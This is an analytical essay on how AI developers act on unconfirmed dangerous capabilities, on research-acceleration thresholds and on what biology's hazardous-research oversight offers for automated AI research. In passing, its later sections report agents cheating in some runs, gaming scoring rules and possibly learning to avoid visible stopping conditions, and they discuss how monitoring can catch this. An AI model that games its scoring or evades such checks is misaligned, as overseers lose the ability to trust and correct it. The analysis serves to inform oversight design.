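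The advantage of waiting depends on the quality of the test. If the test misses half of the dangerous models, a 1% chance of the full harm remains, and the expected loss from waiting rises to 11.1 units, which makes acting at once slightly better. With these figures, waiting is worse once the test misses more than about 44% of dangerous models. Poor elicitation is therefore a reason to act earlier, although developers may be tempted to treat the low scores it produces as a reason to wait. Waiting is also riskier if the model remains in use during the test, because the harm can happen in the meantime.

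### Precautionary decisions since 2025

In 2025, developers started taking precautions against dangerous capabilities they had not confirmed. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold requiring them, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect a week earlier, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, also without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

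Anthropic's decision was sound by the rule above, but a developer that acts early gains little if nobody checks that the safeguard is running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The company disclosed this itself in its August risk report.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a different sort of precaution. The model had already shown it could hack by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, but it was uncertain how much harm would follow if anyone could use it. Anthropic noted that its safety framework did not require the restriction, so the decision was based on judgement rather than a threshold. The company gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, which preserved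 some of the benefit. It made a similar choice with Model 2, the unreleased model in the August report, which Axios reports it had no plans to release.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again acted before the evidence was conclusive. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, and it also paused work and slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published eleven days later, cites the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face intrusion as reasons for securing its research environments and monitoring its models' reasoning more widely.

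Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that after confirming on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI still planned a broad release but gave the strongest hacking tools only to a limited group of testers. By acting on doubt instead of waiting for proof, the company had gained 25 days to prepare. This is a favourable case, since the doubt turned out to be justified and the delay was short.

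### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A model can demonstrate hacking skill, but the threshold for dramatic acceleration is harder to apply because it requires estimating how fast progress is, how fast it would be without AI, and whether the trend will continue.

In April, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to other factors and concluded that the model did not cross this threshold. The August risk report was a closer case. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up below 2x, but the private version that METR reviewed was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2x, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low.

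METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The dispute was therefore mainly about how to describe a case this close to the threshold, and less about whether the models had crossed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

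METR has the stronger argument. At the factor of 1.97 that it calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators, two years of ordinary progress takes about 12.2 months, compared with 12 months at a factor of 2. That difference of less than a week doesn't noticeably change any danger, and the uncertainty in the estimate is many times larger. A threshold has to be drawn somewhere, but a company that is probably just short of it has almost as much reason to prepare as one just past it.

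Anthropic changed its position in stages as it prepared to go public. In its first filing, on October 26, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6 Cotra argued, from METR's newly published assessment of the speed-up, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10 the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on observations of its current models.

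The policy allows a company to act before the evidence is conclusive, since its wording is "observe or expect". Expectations matter because a benchmark trend changes only after the company has finished the models that change it, and the research behind those models is older still. If progress has doubled in speed, a three-month delay in measurement hides as much progress as six months used to produce. A company that waited for observed results would tend to adopt its safeguards one or two models late.

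However, outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test. Zinner points out that the filing omits the size and date of the expected acceleration and the models that would cause it. Anthropic had also removed its forecasts from METR's assessment. This lack of evidence is less suspicious because the company was admitting to a risk. It would be much more troubling if Anthropic had used an unpublished forecast to argue that it was safely below the threshold.

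It is not yet clear what the determination changes, and Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Under the policy, a heavily redacted risk report needs a full external review if it covers a model that crosses the threshold. If no existing model does, that requirement may not apply yet. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, but the July version of the policy remained current.

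### The case against precaution

The most direct objection is that delay harms people. A model that can find flaws in software can also help repair them, so during a delay a small hospital may suffer an attack that the model would have prevented. These losses belong in *C* in the decision rule, and developers can easily underestimate them because nobody knows who the victims are. Restricted release partly answers the objection by giving the model first to those who can protect the most people, but it does less for organisations too small to be chosen as partners. The objection is strongest against long or indefinite delays, and weak against a pause of a few weeks to find out what a model can do.

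False alarms also reduce trust. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous. A developer that waits for proof catches 3 of them and restricts no harmless ones, while a developer that acts on doubt catches all 5 but also restricts 30 harmless models. Only one in seven of the second developer's alarms is genuine, and its staff and customers may well stop taking them seriously. But if each missed model does 1,000 units of harm and each restriction does 10, waiting for proof does 2,030 units of harm in total and acting on doubt does 350. The loss of trust would have to do more than 1,680 units of harm to reverse that result.

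A developer can limit the damage by being exact about what it claims. It can say "we cannot rule this out" rather than "this model is dangerous", because the first statement remains true even if the model later proves harmless. Lifting restrictions promptly when better evidence arrives also helps, though few companies have had occasion to do this in public.

Developers rely most on the argument that rivals will not wait. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep safeguards in place regardless of what other companies did. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Under the decision rule, if a rival is 80% likely to release an equally dangerous model anyway, a delay prevents only a fifth of the 20 units of expected harm. Those 4 units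 are less than the 10 units lost by delaying.

But every company can make this argument. The rival will reason the same way, and both will release something that neither would have released alone. A joint delay could prevent all 20 units and would cost each company less, because neither would lose customers to the other. The argument is also weaker for the company in front, since a developer six months ahead can pause for one month and still lead.

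Under its policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match them. Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

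### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow down. Brinsa reports that the first concern Amodei named was AI's growing role in building its own successors. US state legislators made a similar appeal. OpenAI had begun writing about pacing its own development in August, but it tied the pace to particular safeguards and did not call for a general slowdown.

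In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" proposals must apply across the industry. On the same reading, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. In November, Scripps News (2026) reported METR's finding under the headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

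A company can consistently want a race to slow down while refusing to drop out of it, but its call for a slowdown deserves more weight if it also does things that make an agreement easier to reach. Companies would need to agree on a measure of pace and let someone check it. Anthropic's threshold of double the normal rate could be a first version of that measure, and METR has shown that outsiders can estimate it. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a slowdown that rivals could verify would require some way of sharing such evidence with an inspector they all trust.

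## Review of hazardous research in biology and what it offers for AI

Biology has the longest history of reviewing research whose results might be dangerous. Since the 1970s, biologists and governments have tried voluntary restraint, lists of restricted experiments, reviews based on what an experiment might produce, and bans. Their record is useful to anyone who wants inspectors to check automated AI research.

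### Asilomar and the bird flu dispute

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, roughly 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume them.

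The biologists agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead with ordinary care, riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous would be put off. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, turned these rules into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines still apply, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and has lighter requirements for low-risk research.

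The Asilomar meeting dealt with accidents and largely left aside deliberate misuse, which became the main worry in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human airways. The dispute over this work began only after both teams had finished it and sent their papers to journals.

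In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that two flu papers be published without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Flu researchers stopped similar work for about a year. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers that year. Restricted publication failed partly because nobody had a working system for giving the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

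### US rules from 2012 to 2026

The US government then wrote rules for two overlapping kinds of research. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could misuse its results. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. This is usually harmless, but it can make a germ more dangerous.

| Year | Measure | What triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Policies on dual-use research of concern | One of 15 listed agents and toxins, combined with one of seven kinds of experiment |
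| 2014 | Pause in funding | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease |
| 2017 | Framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens | Research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen |
| 2024 | Combined policy | A longer list of agents, or a foreseeable pandemic pathogen |
| 2025 | Executive order | Research that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society |
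| 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Much the same outcomes, including a substantial risk of achieving one |

The combined policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

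The replacement policy took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bans federal funding for research that would make a biological agent more dangerous in ways such as increasing its spread or its resistance to treatment. A single national panel reviews projects that only might do so and should give its advice within 90 days. In late November, the projects that NIH had flagged were still on hold while the agency worked out its own requirements, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

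### Listed agents and foreseeable results

A list is easy to apply because researchers know which biological agents they work with and can tell in minutes whether a project needs a closer look. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by congressional auditors, found that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. That count includes all work that had to be checked, whether or not it was found to be dangerous. The health department reports the outcomes of such checks to other officials but does not publish them in full, so outsiders can't tell how often a check changed anything.

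A list of agents does not cover dangerous research on agents left off it. The 15 agents included neither coronaviruses nor mousepox, although mousepox research had already produced an unexpected danger. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice reported producing a strain that killed even vaccinated animals. GAO notes that this raised fears of similar changes to smallpox.

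Review triggered by foreseeable results can cover an unlisted agent. But it would probably have missed the mousepox experiment too, at least beforehand, because the scientists were trying to make mice infertile. This kind of review depends on someone foreseeing the result, and people disagree about what is foreseeable. In 2023, GAO found that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the 2017 framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*.

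Only four projects reached that review in the framework's whole life, according to *Research Reviews*, a page by ASPR, the office that coordinated it. Two of these dated from 2013, so only two new projects entered review in about seven years. Reviewers accepted the two older projects with changes and judged the pandemic-pathogen parts of the newer ones unacceptable as proposed. The review therefore affected every project it received, but there is no way to know how many others should have been sent to it.

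The number jumped after the 2025 order, when NIH suspended more than 40 awards and flagged 172 more, according to the Treatment Action Group, an organisation that campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. At least 22 of the suspended awards concerned tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. NIH staff had first shortened the list by judging which projects met the definition. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called this inappropriate and said its deputy director had ordered the staff to submit the full list.

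These numbers show how much the count depends on who interprets the definition and whether they worry more about missing a danger or delaying research needlessly. They are not evidence that danger had been overlooked on this scale, because the definition had become broader and the 2025 count includes projects that only might qualify. In a press report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours tighter control of such research, said that implementation of the 2026 policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

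The new policy is meant to narrow the disagreement. Under it, a project has the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would generally expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and does not if they consider it possible but highly unlikely. One expert could still draw the line at 1% and another at 10%. The national panel may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declared them safe, which gives it some chance of finding out how often those researchers are wrong.

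The benefits of the research are as uncertain as the risks. Of the eight specialists GAO interviewed, four said such work had helped produce vaccines or treatments and four disagreed. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the 2026 restrictions will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

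### Both designs applied to automated AI research

Companies' safety frameworks already work partly like a list, because most of their thresholds are for specific dangers, such as biological weapons or hacking. A developer could also list risky kinds of experiment, such as training a model to write exploits, giving agents internet access, or letting agents change their own training. Software could check every planned run against this list almost instantly, so the review would keep up with automated research.

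A list of hazardous experiments would miss dangers that nobody foresaw. Any sensible list would have included OpenAI's hacking tests, but probably not agents leaving each other notes. If Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general training, a list of hacking experiments would not have covered the training that produced it.

A review based on foreseeable results might have done better there. Programming and hacking overlap enough for a specialist to have predicted that a model much better at programming would also be better at hacking. But the same prediction applies to almost every large training run, so a company would have to review nearly all of them or let its staff shorten the list by judgement, as the NIH staff did.

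People cannot review each experiment beforehand when a system runs thousands. AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent in eight days, while the US panel for biology has 90 days to consider one project. Chen and colleagues' agents carried out 1,601 runs. If each member of a five-person board spent an hour reviewing each run, the board would need about 8,000 working hours, or four years of one person's time.

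Reading a random sample takes less time but mostly reveals behavior that recurs across many runs. If 2.4% of those runs contain cheating, people who read 2% of them, or 32, have about a 54% chance of seeing at least one case. If a hazardous finding appears in only one run, their chance of seeing it is 2%.

The biology policy's rule for unexpected results may be its most useful part for AI. If at any point a project may meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The rule applies even if the scientist didn't predict the result or isn't sure of it, and even if nobody has been harmed, whereas most duties to report AI incidents apply only after harm has occurred. Under a similar rule, the OpenAI employees who saw the alert in June would have had to stop the test if they thought the behaviour might qualify.

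The rule still depends on someone recognising the danger. Under the U.S. Government policy, a laboratory that fails to "recognize and report" an unanticipated danger can lose its federal funding for up to five years. This penalty gives scientists a reason to look carefully at odd results, but it could also discourage them from running the test that would have made the danger obvious. A rule for AI companies would therefore work better if it punished careless testing more than honest mistakes.

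### Programmes, stages and ethics boards

Instead of reviewing each experiment, reviewers could approve a whole research programme with stopping conditions. They would agree on the goal, the computing budget, the tools the agents may use and what the agents may change. The programme would then run without further permission until it met a stopping condition, such as a jump of 10 points on a hacking test or an agent reaching a network it is not allowed to access.

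Large clinical trials work in a similar way. Reviewers approve a plan once, and an independent board may then watch the results and recommend stopping early if patients are being harmed. Under the 2026 biology policy, scientists must also follow an approved plan, stop if the risk increases and have the plan checked at least once a year. A yearly check would be far too slow for a system like AIDE², so software would have to check the conditions continuously.

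Specific stopping conditions cover only anticipated dangers, while a general one, such as "stop after any unexplained improvement", will produce many false alarms. Agents may also learn to avoid a condition they can see, much as the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment found ways around their scoring rules. It would be safer to hide some conditions from the agents and to have a separate system halt their work.

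Another option is to divide the work into stages and run a broader check before each new one. As with tests during training, shorter stages reduce how long a dangerous skill can go unnoticed but require more checks.

A developer can also schedule checks according to expected progress. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. This concentrates testing where models are changing most. But the measure leaves out gains from better scaffolds, so a change of scaffold should also count towards the next check.

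Stages and stopping conditions work well together, because stopping conditions can catch a known danger that appears suddenly between checks, and the checks at each stage can include an open search for unknown dangers. Both still require good elicitation, since a programme that passes a weak test will continue.

A third proposal is to have research ethics boards consider harm to society. Most US universities have boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules these boards should not weigh the long-range effects of applying the findings. A board might therefore not object to a model that could help someone build a weapon if the research involved no human volunteers.

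Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Researchers who want money from the university's AI institute must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several fields comments on each proposal and sometimes asks for changes. The institute releases the money only after the panel finishes its review. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project.

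That is encouraging for such a light process, although the researchers' reports do not show that it prevented any harm. The panel also reviews plans before work begins, and so before any unexpected capability has emerged. An AI company could use a similar panel to decide which programmes to start and which stopping conditions to set, but other people would have to monitor the runs. The panel would also need some power over the company's computing budget, because Stanford's panel has influence only through its ability to delay funding.

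### Publishing a hazardous finding

After research has produced something dangerous, reviewers can still influence who learns of it and when. The 2026 policy counts dangerous information among the possible harms and requires scientists to plan for it, but lets journals decide whether to give risky papers extra review.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of careful handling of hazardous research. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything harmful. The team, led from Microsoft, found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some orders for them would pass these checks. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

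The researchers handled the finding like a software vulnerability. They told biosecurity specialists and the makers of the screening software in confidence, helped develop fixes, and published in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began. The fixed software still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins judged most likely to work. The paper left out the most sensitive data and code, which are held by a separate organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. It reviews who is asking and why before giving access.

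The team arranged a way to share the details before the paper appeared, which solved the problem that had prevented restricted publication in 2012. It also helped that the team knew from the start what a dangerous result would look like, and that a small number of software makers could repair most of the weakness. Anthropic similarly told HAWK's designers about the attack before publishing it. A company whose agents produced dozens of such findings a week could not spend two years on each, and it might not notice some of them.

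Repairs also protect only those who use them. A US policy issued on November 5, 2026, will require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check orders with approved software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not apply to privately funded buyers.

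### How far the comparison holds

Biology's rules rely on two kinds of power that governments mostly lack over AI companies. US laboratories that hold certain dangerous agents must register with the government, whoever pays for the work. For most other research, the government relies on conditions attached to its grants. AI companies generally fund their research privately and need no licence to do it, so an AI version of the 2026 biology policy would have little force without a new law.

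Oversight of private research is weak in biology too. The 2025 order called for a strategy on it within 180 days, but the policy issued in July 2026 says only that a working group will explore further measures. The policy also mostly exempts work done entirely on computers, which would include the drug-discovery program that proposed toxic molecules. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor AI in biology instead.

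AI research is in some ways easier to supervise than biology. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, while many laboratories can alter a virus. A company can log everything its agents do, pause a run without spoiling it, and repeat it later under closer observation. Software makers can often fix a flaw within days of its discovery, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer.

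Software can be copied instantly and at almost no cost. Someone who reads about a dangerous virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a DNA supplier may refuse the order, whereas someone who obtains a working attack program needs only a computer and an unpatched target. Most of the review of AI research must therefore happen before a model or a finding leaves the company.
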